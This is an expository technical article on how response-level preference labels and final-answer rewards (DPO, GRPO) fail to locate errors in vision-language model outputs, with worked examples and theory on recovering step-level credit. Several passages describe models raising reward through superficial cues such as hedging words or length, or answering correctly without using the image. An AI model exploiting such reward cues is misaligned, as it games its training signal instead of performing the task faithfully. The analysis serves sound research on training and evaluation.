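# Response-level preference supervision and the problem of locating errors in multimodal model outputs

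## What does a response-level preference tell a model that describes or reasons about images?

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and writes text. People use such models to describe photographs, read charts, draft radiology reports and solve geometry problems from a diagram. Late in training, developers refine the model with feedback on answers it has written. Much of that feedback is a response-level signal, a single judgement per answer, such as whether it is better than another response or whether its final answer is correct. Localised supervision is feedback on part of the output, such as a phrase, a step of reasoning or a region of the image.

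Several research groups, including Min, Zhou and colleagues (2026) in *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models*, hold that response-level signals are too coarse for work with images, because one judgement does not identify which phrase or step was wrong. How far they are right depends on what the signals contain and how training uses them.

### How the model reads an image and writes an answer

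Alibaba's Qwen3-VL models have a typical design with three parts: a vision encoder, a small connecting network called the merger, and a language model (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). Encoders of this type divide the image into a grid of small squares, or patches, and turn each patch into a list of numbers. The patches also exchange information, so each list reflects both local detail and the wider scene (*From Pixels to Prompts*, 2026). The merger then compresses each two-by-two block of patches into one visual token. By the formula in *VTCBench* (2025), an image of 896 × 896 pixels becomes 784 visual tokens: 56 × 56 patches of 16 pixels a side, divided by four.

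The user's question becomes tokens too, each a word or a piece of a word. Visual and text tokens enter the language model as one stream, but the model learns to predict only the text, a point that the *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) makes explicit. It writes its answer one token at a time, and each choice depends on the image, the question and everything it has written so far. The probability of a whole response is therefore a product of token probabilities, as in the formulation in *Genesis* (2026), and the logarithm of that product is a sum:

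$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid v, q) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid v, q, y_{<t})$$

Here $v$ is the image, $q$ is the question, $y_t$ is the $t$-th of the $T$ tokens in the response $y$, and $\pi_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$.

### What goes wrong in an answer

In an invented example, a photograph shows a kitchen table with three mugs on it and a grey cat underneath. The user asks the model to describe the photograph and say how many more mugs are needed to serve five guests. The model writes: "This is a kitchen. Three mugs and a vase stand on the table. A black cat sits under it. For five guests you need one more mug."

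The room, the mugs and the position of the cat are right. The vase does not exist and the cat is the wrong colour. These are hallucinations, statements that the image does not support. Park, Kim and Kim (2025), in *HalLoc*, a dataset for finding hallucinations word by word, sort them into four types:

- An object hallucination names something absent, like the vase.
- An attribute hallucination gives an object a wrong property, like the black cat.
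- A relationship hallucination gets the interaction or relative position of two objects wrong. Putting the cat on the table would be one.
- A scene hallucination gets the setting wrong, for instance by calling the kitchen an office.

Each type of error has a rule for which words to mark. If a caption mentions a vase that isn't in the image, only the object's name is marked. If it gets a cat's color wrong, both "black" and "cat" are marked, even though the image does contain a cat. The marked words are usually few. Captions in HalLoc average 57.5 words, of which 2.7 are hallucinated, but GPT-4 inserted these errors deliberately, so the ratio doesn't measure how often models err in use.

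The last sentence of the kitchen answer contains a different kind of error. The model correctly counted three mugs but then calculated five minus three as one instead of two. This is a reasoning error, an invalid inference or calculation from what the model read in the image. A perception error is a misreading of an object, number, position or label in the image. If the model had counted four mugs, its subtraction would have been correct, and the same wrong "one more" would have come from a perception error.

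Papers differ slightly in how they separate perception errors from reasoning errors. *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) and *ThinkWise* (2026) both classify arithmetic slips separately. *Seeing with You* (2026) counts them as reasoning errors, and classifies a failure as a perception error whenever a misreading caused the later mistakes. These differences make the share of perception errors hard to compare across papers. The 67.0% figure in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* is best read as a sign that misreading is common.

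Perception and reasoning errors often occur in the same response. *DyCo-RL* (Lin, Shu and colleagues, 2026) gives a geometry case in which a three-billion-parameter model misreads angle ADE as 80° and then asserts, without justification, that another angle equals it. The paper also examines 200 wrong responses from that model on two sets of visual mathematics problems. Annotators with graduate training in mathematics labelled each span (a continuous run of words) as perception or reasoning and as right or wrong. Every response had at least one wrong span of each kind, but 5,157 of the 6,875 labelled tokens, or 75%, were in spans that were locally correct. These results come from one small model, and larger models may show other proportions.

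### Preference pairs and DPO

Preference data start with two or more responses to the same image and question. *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (2023) describes an early collection in which crowdworkers compared two responses at a time, using a template that directed their attention to hallucinations, and supplied preferences on about 10,000 items. Another model can also judge the responses. According to *Understanding Alignment in Multimodal LLMs* (2024), the makers of VLFeedback, a widely used dataset, sampled responses from a pool of 12 models and had OpenAI's GPT-4V rate them.

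Annotators sometimes record more than a ranking. According to the *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), annotators for ByteDance's Seed1.5-VL rated several candidate responses on a five-level scale, highlighted hallucinations and other faults, and wrote explanations. But the reward model that the team trained for this stage takes two responses and produces one token indicating which is better.

A preference label reflects whatever the judge weighed, including wording. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined VLFeedback pairs whose two responses were nearly the same length. Hedges such as "likely" and "suggests" appeared 1.48 times as often in the preferred responses as in the rejected ones.

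Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses, one marked as preferred, without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced the method for text. It starts from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of comparisons in which each response has a hidden reward. The probability that a judge prefers one response to another is $\sigma$ of the difference between their rewards, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. The older procedure fitted a reward model to the labels, then used reinforcement learning to train the model to produce responses that the reward model scored higher, with a penalty for drifting from a frozen reference model (normally the model as it stood before this stage).

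Rafailov and colleagues used the fact that the best possible model under that penalty has a known form. Rearranged, it expresses the reward of a response through the model's own probabilities:

$$r(v,q,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid v,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid v,q)} + \beta \log Z(v,q)$$

The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the penalty binds. The term with $Z$ depends only on the image and question, so it is the same for both responses in a pair and cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is the implicit reward, $\hat r_\theta$, and it splits into tokens just as the log-probability did:

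$$\hat r_\theta(v,q,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid v,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid v,q)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid v,q,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid v,q,y_{<t})}$$

A token adds to the reward if the trained model finds it more probable than the reference model does, and subtracts if less. For a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$, the DPO loss is

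$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(v,q,y^+) - \hat r_\theta(v,q,y^-)\big)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset. At the start the two models are identical, every log-ratio is zero, and the loss on each pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Suppose that after some training the log-ratios of the preferred response add up to 2 and those of the rejected one to −1, with $\beta = 0.1$. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.1, the margin between them is 0.3, and the loss has fallen to about 0.55. Only the two sums enter the calculation, as Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Fine-Grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs*, point out.

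Each update raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. A single weight, $\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_\theta(v,q,y^-) - \hat r_\theta(v,q,y^+))$, scales the whole change for a pair. It is large when the model ranks the rejected response higher and shrinks as the preferred response's margin grows.

### Final-answer rewards and GRPO

Many questions about images have an answer that a program can check. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) defines a final-answer reward as 1 if the response's final answer matches the reference answer and 0 if not. For science and mathematics problems, the Seed1.5-VL team told the model to put its answer inside a fixed marker, so that a program could extract it and compare it with the reference as a mathematical expression. The team chose not to supervise the written reasoning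 because it wanted to leave the model free to explore better ways of thinking, so the reward model received only the solution. Alibaba's team likewise used rules and code execution for checkable tasks, and had a judge model score open-ended responses against a reference.

Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, is a common way to learn from these rewards. It comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which applied it to text-only mathematics. The model writes a group of $G$ responses to the same question, each gets a reward $R_i$, and GRPO compares that reward with the rest of the group:

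$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

The result is the advantage, which determines how strongly a token is reinforced or discouraged. With four responses and rewards 1, 0, 0, 1, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1, +1. If only the first response had been right, its advantage would have been about +1.73 and the others' about −0.58 each, so a correct response gets more weight when it is rare. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the group provides no training signal.

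GRPO assigns a response's advantage to each of its tokens. It multiplies the advantage by the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one, limits how much a change in that ratio can raise the objective, and averages the results over the response. If the kitchen answer were one of the two failures in the group of four, every token in it, including "kitchen" and "one", would have an advantage of −1.

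### From the whole response to a single token

Feedback can be finer than this, to various degrees. Applied to the kitchen answer, the scale runs as follows.

| Unit | What feedback at this level could record |
|---|---|
| Response | The answer is wrong, or worse than another answer |
| Sentence | "Three mugs and a vase stand on the table" contains a mistake; "This is a kitchen" does not |
| Step | The subtraction from five guests to one more mug is invalid |
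| Span | "and a vase" is wrong, "three mugs" is right |
| Token | "black" and "cat" each carry a mark of their own |
| Image region | The area under the table shows a grey cat |

A step is one unit of a written chain of reasoning, often a sentence or a short paragraph, so those two rows can coincide. Unlike the others, the image region is part of the input, and it provides evidence for or against a span. Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues give a medical example that needs both a span and an image region. Two readings of a chest X-ray differ only in whether they place an opacity in the left or the right lower lobe. A response-level label records which reading is better. A finer label would also record that the preference depends on the word "left", and which part of the X-ray supports it.

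Existing tools for detecting hallucinations evaluate units of different sizes. In the comparison by Park and colleagues, GAVIE scores whole responses, MHalDetect judges sentences, and CHAIR works on tokens. FAITHScore breaks a response into atomic facts, which are single claims that can be checked separately. Finer-grained training usually uses a process reward model, which scores the steps or spans of a response instead of only the whole. *DeepSeekMath* includes a version of GRPO in which such a model gives each step its own reward, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised rewards from the steps that end at or after it.

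An annotator can locate an error without knowing what kind it is. If the model had replied only "You need one more mug," an annotator could mark "one" as wrong but could not tell whether the model had miscounted the mugs or subtracted incorrectly. Feedback can also identify the kind of error without locating it, as when a reviewer reports that a long caption contains an invented object but does not say which one.

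*MMErroR* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could identify the type of an error when told that one was present. It used 1,997 chains of reasoning about images, each with exactly one error that GPT-5 had planted and human experts had checked. The models had to choose from four types: misreading the image, misapplying knowledge, misunderstanding the question, or faulty reasoning. The best of twelve models from around the start of 2026, Gemini-3-Pro-Preview, chose correctly in 66.65% of cases, compared with 23.45% for random choice and 89.52% for the stronger group of human experts. When the models could also answer that there was no error, the best score fell to 61.39%. These chains, with one planted error each, are simpler than the responses that Lin and colleagues annotated, where a misreading and a bad inference always appeared together.

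## Why can one score not show which part of a response is wrong?

### How much one label leaves open

Shi and colleagues planted exactly one error in each of their chains of reasoning, so the error in a five-step chain could be in any of five places. A model's own response may contain more than one error. If a developer knows only that a five-step response contains some error, any combination of steps could be wrong. Each step is either right or wrong, which gives $2^5 = 32$ possible patterns, and the label rules out only the one in which every step is right, leaving 31.

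Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is the information gained from answering a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Picking out one of 31 equally likely patterns takes $\log_2 31$, or about 4.95 bits. A label with two possible values supplies at most 1 bit, and it supplies the full bit only when both values were equally likely beforehand.

Treating all the patterns as equally likely is pessimistic, since it implies that the model errs on half its steps. If each step is instead right with probability 0.87, independently of the rest, about half of all responses are flawless. The uncertainty about the pattern is then only 2.8 bits, and the label removes about one bit of it on average. But a label of "wrong" raises the uncertainty to about 3.6 bits, because it rules out the single most likely pattern, in which every step is right, and leaves only the patterns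 with errors.

The gap widens as responses get longer. A response of twenty steps has over a million possible patterns of right and wrong steps, but the label still supplies at most one bit. *On-Policy Distillation*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, says that reinforcement learning in general provides a fixed number of bits of feedback per attempt, however many tokens the attempt contains. The post compares this to learning chess from wins and losses alone, without a coach to point out bad moves. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) calls the single number an information bottleneck and attributes the problem to it rather than to reinforcement learning itself. A five-level rating raises the limit to about 2.3 bits, but a rating of two out of five still doesn't show which step is wrong.

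The two common response-level signals are final-answer rewards and preference labels. A final-answer reward of 1 shows that the answer matched, but the steps may still be wrong. A preference label does not establish that the rejected response contains an error, since it may just be duller. Even if an ideal judge always picked the response with fewer wrong steps, the choice would not show which steps were wrong. If two responses have five steps each, and each step is either right or wrong, there are 1,024 possible patterns. In 252 of these, the responses have the same number of wrong steps. The judge's choice rules out half of the other 772, leaving 386.

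### One coefficient for every token

The missing information would matter less if training changed only the tokens at fault. The gradients of DPO and GRPO show that it doesn't.

For DPO, write $m = \hat r_\theta(v,q,y^+) - \hat r_\theta(v,q,y^-)$ for the margin between the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses. The loss on one pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$, and its derivative with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. The reference model is frozen, so only the trained model contributes to the gradient of the margin:

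$$\nabla_\theta m = \beta\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid v,q) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid v,q)\big]$$

Multiplying the two, and writing each log-probability as a sum over tokens, gives

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\,\beta\,\sigma(-m)\left[\sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+_t \mid v,q,y^+_{<t}) - \sum_{t} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^-_t \mid v,q,y^-_{<t})\right]$$

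This is the gradient that Rafailov and colleagues give, written out token by token. The factor $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ multiplies both sums. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a margin of 0.3, it is about 0.043, so each token's gradient is multiplied by +0.043 in the preferred response and by −0.043 in the rejected one. If the kitchen answer is the rejected one, the tokens in "three mugs" have the same coefficient as those in "a vase".

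Applying the same coefficient to every token does not change them all by exactly the same amount. A model gives each possible next token a raw score, then converts these scores into probabilities. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own raw score is $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability. A token at 0.95 therefore gets a push of 0.05 times the coefficient, and a token at 0.40 gets 0.60 times the coefficient. These differences depend on the model's confidence, not on whether the token is correct, so the more confident the model is in a hallucinated token, the smaller the push that token gets.

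When both responses open with the same words, the terms for those words are identical and cancel in the difference. After the first word that differs, the model has a different context for each response, so even a sentence that appears in both contributes two separate terms.

GRPO is simpler. *DeepSeekMath* writes the gradient of several training methods in one form, as each token's log-probability gradient times a "gradient coefficient". If the model makes a single update after each round of sampling, the coefficient for token $t$ of response $i$ is

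$$\hat A_i + \beta\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i,t} \mid v,q,y_{i,<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid v,q,y_{i,<t})} - 1\right)$$

where $\beta$ is now the weight of GRPO's own penalty for drifting from the reference model. The second term does vary from token to token, but it measures only drift. At the value used in *DeepSeekMath*, 0.04, a token that has become twice as probable as under the reference model gets −0.02 from it. The advantage is typically around plus or minus 1, and with a response-level reward it is the same for every token.

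So a misreading in a correct response gets reinforced. Suppose the model counts four mugs on the kitchen table, then subtracts four from five and gets two. The two mistakes cancel, the answer is right, and in a group with rewards 1, 0, 0, 1 the word "four" has an advantage of +1. *Structured Role-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows two such responses from a model trained with GRPO, both to problems from MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams. In one, the model took expressions for side lengths to be angles and still reached the correct answer. In the other, it misidentified the structure of a solid and still derived the correct formula. These are hand-picked cases from an evaluation, so they don't show how common the problem is, but in training either response could have earned the full reward for accuracy.

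Failed responses have the reverse problem, because a negative advantage would discourage their correct tokens along with the wrong ones. In the wrong responses that Lin and colleagues annotated, three quarters of the labelled tokens were in locally correct spans. *Reinforcing Multimodal Reasoning via Token-Level Perception-Grounded Advantage Estimation* (2026) also traces failures to a subset of tokens. It compares tokens from failed and correct responses by how uncertain the model was at each token and how much the token depended on the image. Some tokens in the failed responses were statistical outliers, and human evaluators confirmed that these tokens set off the failures.

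An error can also begin earlier in a response than where it becomes visible. Thinking Machines had a large model grade every token of a smaller model's answer to a text-only trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The smaller model had treated the question as plain arithmetic and ignored the melting. The large model gave the heaviest penalties to tokens that began the phrases leading to this mistake. A final-answer reward depends only on the final answer, which was wrong but got no penalty here because it followed predictably from the earlier tokens.

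*Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes what goes wrong in a formula. Assume that a response's advantage is the sum of contributions $a_1, \dots, a_T$ from its tokens. Nobody observes these contributions; they are there for the analysis. The update for token $t$ then splits in two:

$$\hat A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_t = \underbrace{a_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_t}_{\text{its own contribution}} + \underbrace{\Big(\sum_{\tau \neq t} a_\tau\Big)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_t}_{\text{credit belonging to other tokens}}$$

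Suppose a response has five steps, standing in for tokens, and four contribute +0.2 each while one contributes −1.8. The response's advantage is −1, and every step receives it. Each good step should receive +0.2, but the other four steps add −1.2, so training makes the good step less likely. In a long response, most of the advantage assigned to each token comes from the other tokens. If the contributions were independent and equally variable, the advantage of a 100-token response would have 100 times the variance of any one token's contribution.

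The credit a token borrows from the rest of its response varies between responses, so more data can reduce its effect. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) proves that with large groups, the average GRPO update credits each token for how much it changes the chance of success. Many labels together might therefore locate an error even though one label does not.

### Pairs in which both responses are flawed

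The better response in a preference pair may also be wrong. *RLHF-V*, a project by Yu, Yao and colleagues that collects corrections from human annotators, gives the example of a photograph of a clock tower. One response puts a clock face on each side of the tower, reads the time as 11:50 and describes orange and pink flags. The other reads the time as about 11:20, places the flags in the top left corner and mentions several people scattered through the scene. The annotators corrected all of these details. In their versions, the clock face is on the front, the time is 15:26, and the flags are red, green, yellow and blue and fly in the top right corner. They also replaced the mention of people with a description of trees behind the buildings.

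Neither of the original responses is clearly better. Yu and colleagues report that annotators usually disagree on how to rank responses that each have merits and flaws, and that this has lowered the quality of existing preference data. If two annotators label the pair in opposite ways, the DPO updates from their labels cancel exactly at the start of training, when the margin is zero.

Even if everyone preferred the response with 11:50, the pair would still train the model to repeat an error, one that amounts to half a day of sightseeing. By the gradient above, DPO raises the log-probability of "11:50" with the same coefficient as everything else in that response, and lowers that of "11:20". The correct time appears in neither response, so no term in the gradient raises its log-probability directly.

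Yu and colleagues break down the difference $Y$ between a preferred and a rejected response as

$$Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n$$

The equation is schematic. $Y_p$ is the behaviour that people actually prefer, such as describing the flags correctly. $Y_s$ is superficial bias, meaning features that occur with the preferred responses in a dataset but do not affect human judgement, such as more frequent use of certain words. If the preferred descriptions often ended in flourishes like the "festive touch" that one response credits to the flags, those flourishes would be part of $Y_s$. $Y_n$ is linguistic noise, the many ways of saying the same thing. For example, one of the clock-tower responses begins "The image features" and the other begins "The image shows", which is an unimportant difference in wording.

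A ranking label combines all of this, but the parts harm training in different ways. Noise doesn't push the model in any particular direction, so its main effect is that more labels are needed to average it out. Superficial bias rewards particular words, so a model can raise its reward by using them without describing images any better, and more labels with the same bias would only reinforce this. The hedging words that appeared more often in VLFeedback's preferred responses could be an example, although careful readers sometimes want hedging.

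Even $Y_p$ combines helpfulness with accuracy about the image. The template in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* asked crowdworkers to distinguish responses that were only less helpful from responses that contradicted the image, but the training used a single reward model for both. If an annotator prefers a thorough answer with one invented object to a short, accurate one, the combined score does not show that they chose it for its detail and despite the invented object.

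Yu and colleagues' remedy is to have annotators correct the wrong segments, which also supplies the missing right answer.

### What images add

The argument so far also applies to text-only models, with small changes, but images add a second place where an error can start. Min and colleagues object that a final-answer reward gives little guidance about whether the model misread the image or reasoned badly afterward, and these two errors need different fixes.

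The failures are also hard to tell apart by reading the response. Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding the Score*, point out that a single misreading can ruin a whole solution even when every later step is consistent with the one before. They add that scoring each step separately doesn't fully solve the problem, because a low score may reflect a bad inference or a scoring model that has itself misread the image. A high score can also be wrong, as in their example of a scoring model that rewarded a fluent step about a "cylindrical hole" that did not exist.

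Jiang and colleagues measured how much perception text and reasoning text each depend on the image. They had Qwen2.5-VL models with three and seven billion parameters write a perception part followed by a reasoning part. Then they kept each response fixed, masked the image and recomputed the probability of every token. For the larger model on MathVerse, the average log-probability of perception tokens fell by 0.21, which multiplies a typical token's probability by about 0.81. For reasoning tokens, it fell by 0.01, a factor of 0.99. When they instead kept the image and removed the written perception, the average for reasoning tokens fell by 0.13. The other three combinations of model and test set gave the same ordering.

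This supports the idea that the model's reasoning relies mostly on what it has written about the image, and less on the image itself. If the model misreads the image, it reasons from the misreading as if it were fact. GRPO then gives the misreading and the valid deduction from it the same advantage.

A model can also answer a question about an image correctly without using the image. In another test, Jiang and colleagues swapped the image for an unrelated one and had the models answer again. Accuracy fell sharply, for instance from 42.8% to 15.8% for the larger model on MathVerse, so the models did use the images. But with the wrong image, they still correctly answered between 22% and 28% of the questions they had gotten right before. Some of that may be luck. A final-answer reward would score these answers the same as other correct ones.

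Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, work out how little a model can lose by ignoring the image. They consider ordinary supervised training, where the loss is the negative log-probability of the reference answer. With $A$ for the answer, $V$ for the image and $Q$ for the question, they prove that

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{best without image}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{best}} = H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q,V) = I(A;V \mid Q)$$

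Here $H$ is the remaining uncertainty about the answer, and the difference $I$ measures how much the image reduces that uncertainty for a model that already has the question. If 95% of the bananas in a dataset are yellow and the image always determines the colour, a model that ignores the image has a loss only about 0.29 bits higher than a perfect model's, so the loss favours using the image only slightly.

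The proof does not cover GRPO, but the banana example also applies there, and the result is worse. A model that always answers "yellow" gets an average reward of 0.95. Its responses in each group are either all correct or all wrong, so every advantage is zero, and GRPO does nothing to make the model use the picture, even when the banana is green.

The share of real questions that models can answer without the image varies a great deal. Across the ten domains that Ahmed and colleagues tested, from chest X-rays to scanned documents, at least one of five models answered 46% of the questions correctly with no image. Taking the best of five overstates how well a typical model guesses. Having the image raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point in one domain and 77 in another, so the worry is serious for some training sets and slight for others.

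Medical questions seem especially easy to answer without the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six widely used benchmarks and found that four leading models of the time, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Pro, kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. That figure includes whatever the models would score by chance. A second experiment gives stronger evidence. The team trained a text-only model with three billion parameters on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On held-out questions from the same dataset, it beat the leading multimodal models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the reference ones. So on that dataset, neither a correct answer nor a fluent explanation is evidence that a model used the X-ray.

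Preference labels have the same gap, since a judge may have looked at the image but the training may not use it. *mDPO* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) trained a three-billion-parameter model with DPO on 10,000 preference pairs, then repeated the training with all the images removed. The two versions scored about the same on a hallucination benchmark. This is limited evidence that the training ignored the images, because DPO with images had only raised the score from 2.11 to 2.28 on a scale of zero to six, which left little improvement to lose.

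In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test using reward models that predict which response the judge preferred. They trained models on each of three preference datasets, with and without the images. On new pairs from the same dataset, the text-only models were on average only 1.2 percentage points less accurate. For models trained with images, accuracy fell from 91.4% on pairs from the same dataset to 68.1% on pairs from the other two. On these unfamiliar pairs, their accuracy was 39.5 points lower when a text-only model was wrong than when it was right, which suggests that the models trained with images relied on much the same cues in the text.

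Length was one such cue, but balancing the lengths in the test pairs reduced the text-only models' accuracy only slightly. One of the three datasets was RLHF-V, in which Yu and colleagues had intended their corrections to keep out superficial bias. The preferred response was still the longer one in 67.8% of its pairs, and a text-only model picked the preferred response 85.5% of the time, compared with 87.0% for a model given the images.

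## Can the location of errors be recovered from many response-level labels?

One label doesn't show where an error is, but developers train on thousands of labels, which together can contain information that no single label does. In an invented example, a judge reads descriptions of the kitchen photograph, gives a point for each true claim, subtracts one for each false claim, and reports only the total. A description with three mugs and a vase scores 0, one with three mugs and a black cat also scores 0, and one with a vase and a black cat scores −2. If $m$, $v$ and $c$ are the points for the mugs, the vase and the cat, then $m+v=0$, $m+c=0$ and $v+c=-2$. The only solution is $m=1$, $v=-1$, $c=-1$, so the vase and the black cat are wrong, although the judge never identified either error.

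This works because the same claims recur in different combinations and the judge's total adds up the errors in each description. If the judge had reported only that each description contained an error, any two of the three claims could be false, or all three. Theorists have proved results about response-level labels that seem to contradict each other, and much of the conflict comes from differences in how often claims recur and how the label combines them.

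### Recovering step rewards from totals

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, make the main theoretical case against the coarseness argument. They treat a response as $H$ steps. At each step the model is in some state $s_h$, takes an action $a_h$ and earns a reward $r^\star(s_h,a_h)$ that nobody records. The training data are responses from an earlier model, $\pi_{\text{off}}$, each with only its total reward $R$. Their method is the kitchen algebra on a larger scale. From a set $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate reward functions, it picks the one whose step rewards add up most closely to the recorded totals:

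$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_{(\tau, R)} \big(r(\tau) - R\big)^2, \qquad r(\tau) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h, a_h)$$

Here $\tau$ is a response. This is ordinary least squares, and it assigns a reward to every step. A developer can fit it on half the data, use it to fill in step rewards for the other half, and run any training method that expects step rewards.

With $n$ labelled responses and totals between 0 and 1, they prove that for any model $\pi$, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

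$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}}(\pi, \pi_{\text{off}})\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the model's true average reward, $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is its average according to the learned rewards, and $\lesssim$ hides a constant. Quadrupling the number of labels halves the error. Responses twice as long need eight times as many labels for the same error. This is a substantial increase, but the number of labels grows only as a fixed power of the length. The claim that learning from totals is no harder "up to polynomial factors" refers to this growth.

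The coefficient $C_{\text{sa}}$ measures state-action coverage. It is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often the new model takes an action in a state to how often the old model did. Suppose that a response consists of 20 choices between a good and a bad option, that the state records only which choice comes next, and that the old model chose at random. A new model that always chooses well takes each good option twice as often as the old one, so $C_{\text{sa}}=2$. The corresponding ratio for whole responses is about a million, because the old model writes the perfect response once in $2^{20}$ attempts. Most earlier analyses of DPO relied on this kind of whole-response ratio.

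Coverage of single steps is not obviously enough, because a learned reward function that overrates one step and underrates another may still give the right total for a response. Jia and colleagues deal with this by assuming that what follows a state depends only on the state, not on how the response reached it. When many responses pass through one state, any of their openings can then occur with any of their continuations. If the learned rewards were badly off for some openings and not for others, some of these combinations would have the wrong total, which would have worsened the fit.

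Their theorem bounds the error in average totals, but it does not show that the learned function can locate mistakes. The function could score every first step 0.1 too high and every second step 0.1 too low, and the totals would still match. This shift would not harm training, because it favours no choice over another. But a developer who wanted to mark the faulty step for a user would need a stronger guarantee.

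The result extends to preferences. Maximum likelihood under the Bradley–Terry model replaces least squares, and the bound keeps its dependence on $H$ and $C_{\text{sa}}$ but gains a factor of $V e^{2V}$, where $V$ is the largest possible total reward. That factor is about 7 for $V=1$ and about 110,000 for $V=5$. The authors attribute it to the Bradley–Terry model, not to their proof. When one response is far better than another, judges nearly always agree, so their labels give little information about how much better it is.

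Jia and colleagues prove a similar bound for DPO, but they acknowledge that it loses its advantage for language models that write token by token. In these models, the state is the entire text so far, so the last state contains the whole response and state-action coverage becomes coverage of whole responses. Two descriptions that open differently never share a state again, even if both go on to say "a grey cat sits under the table". In the example of 20 choices, the ratio therefore rises from 2 to about a million. The bound is more useful in areas such as robotics, where different paths can lead to the same state.

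The paper also considers a developer who can restart the model from any step and see how the continuations turn out. The developer can then reward each step by its advantage, which is how much the step changes the expected final reward. The best model under these rewards is also the best under the true ones, but this can fail if each step is rewarded by the expected final reward itself.

### Shared openings in GRPO

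GRPO already makes a rough version of this measurement whenever several responses in a group begin with the same words. In the case where the model counted four mugs, subtracted wrongly and still reached the right answer, the word "four" had an advantage of +1. Suppose the group's four responses have rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1, and both failures begin with the same words as that response, up to and including "four". The token "four" then has the same context and gradient in all three responses, and its advantages add up to +1 − 1 − 1 = −1. The other correct response contains "three" instead, which keeps its advantage of +1. The group's combined update therefore discourages the misreading, although the response with the wrong subtraction would have reinforced it alone.

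Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove that this holds in general. For a set $\lambda$ of responses that share a token and everything before it, the advantages on that token sum to

$$\sum_{i \in \lambda} \hat A_i = |\lambda| \cdot \frac{\text{mean}_{i \in \lambda}(R_i) - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

where $|\lambda|$ is the number of responses in the set. So GRPO with one reward per response is equivalent to a method that scores each shared stretch of text by the average reward of the responses that contain it. The proof assumes one update per round of sampling. It also assumes a common variant of GRPO that weights every token in the group equally. The original divides by the length of each response first, so the three pushes on "four" would not have quite the same size.

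The authors then trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on text-only mathematics problems and checked how often its responses overlapped. With six responses per group, all but 12 of 6,700 groups (99.8%) had the branching structure that gives some tokens a step-level score. With 36 responses per group, all 1,100 groups had it. The share of tokens inside shared openings also rose sharply as the model's accuracy levelled off.

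These percentages overstate how well GRPO can locate errors. A group can count when two of its responses share only their first word. After two responses diverge, each token again carries the advantage of its own response, even if both later contain the same sentence. A shared stretch may also appear in only two or three responses, which makes its average reward a very noisy estimate. The result does refute the claim that GRPO never distinguishes one part of a response from another. But the argument still holds for everything after the responses' shared opening, which could be most of the text in a description of a photograph, since one response may begin "This is a kitchen" and another "The image shows a kitchen".

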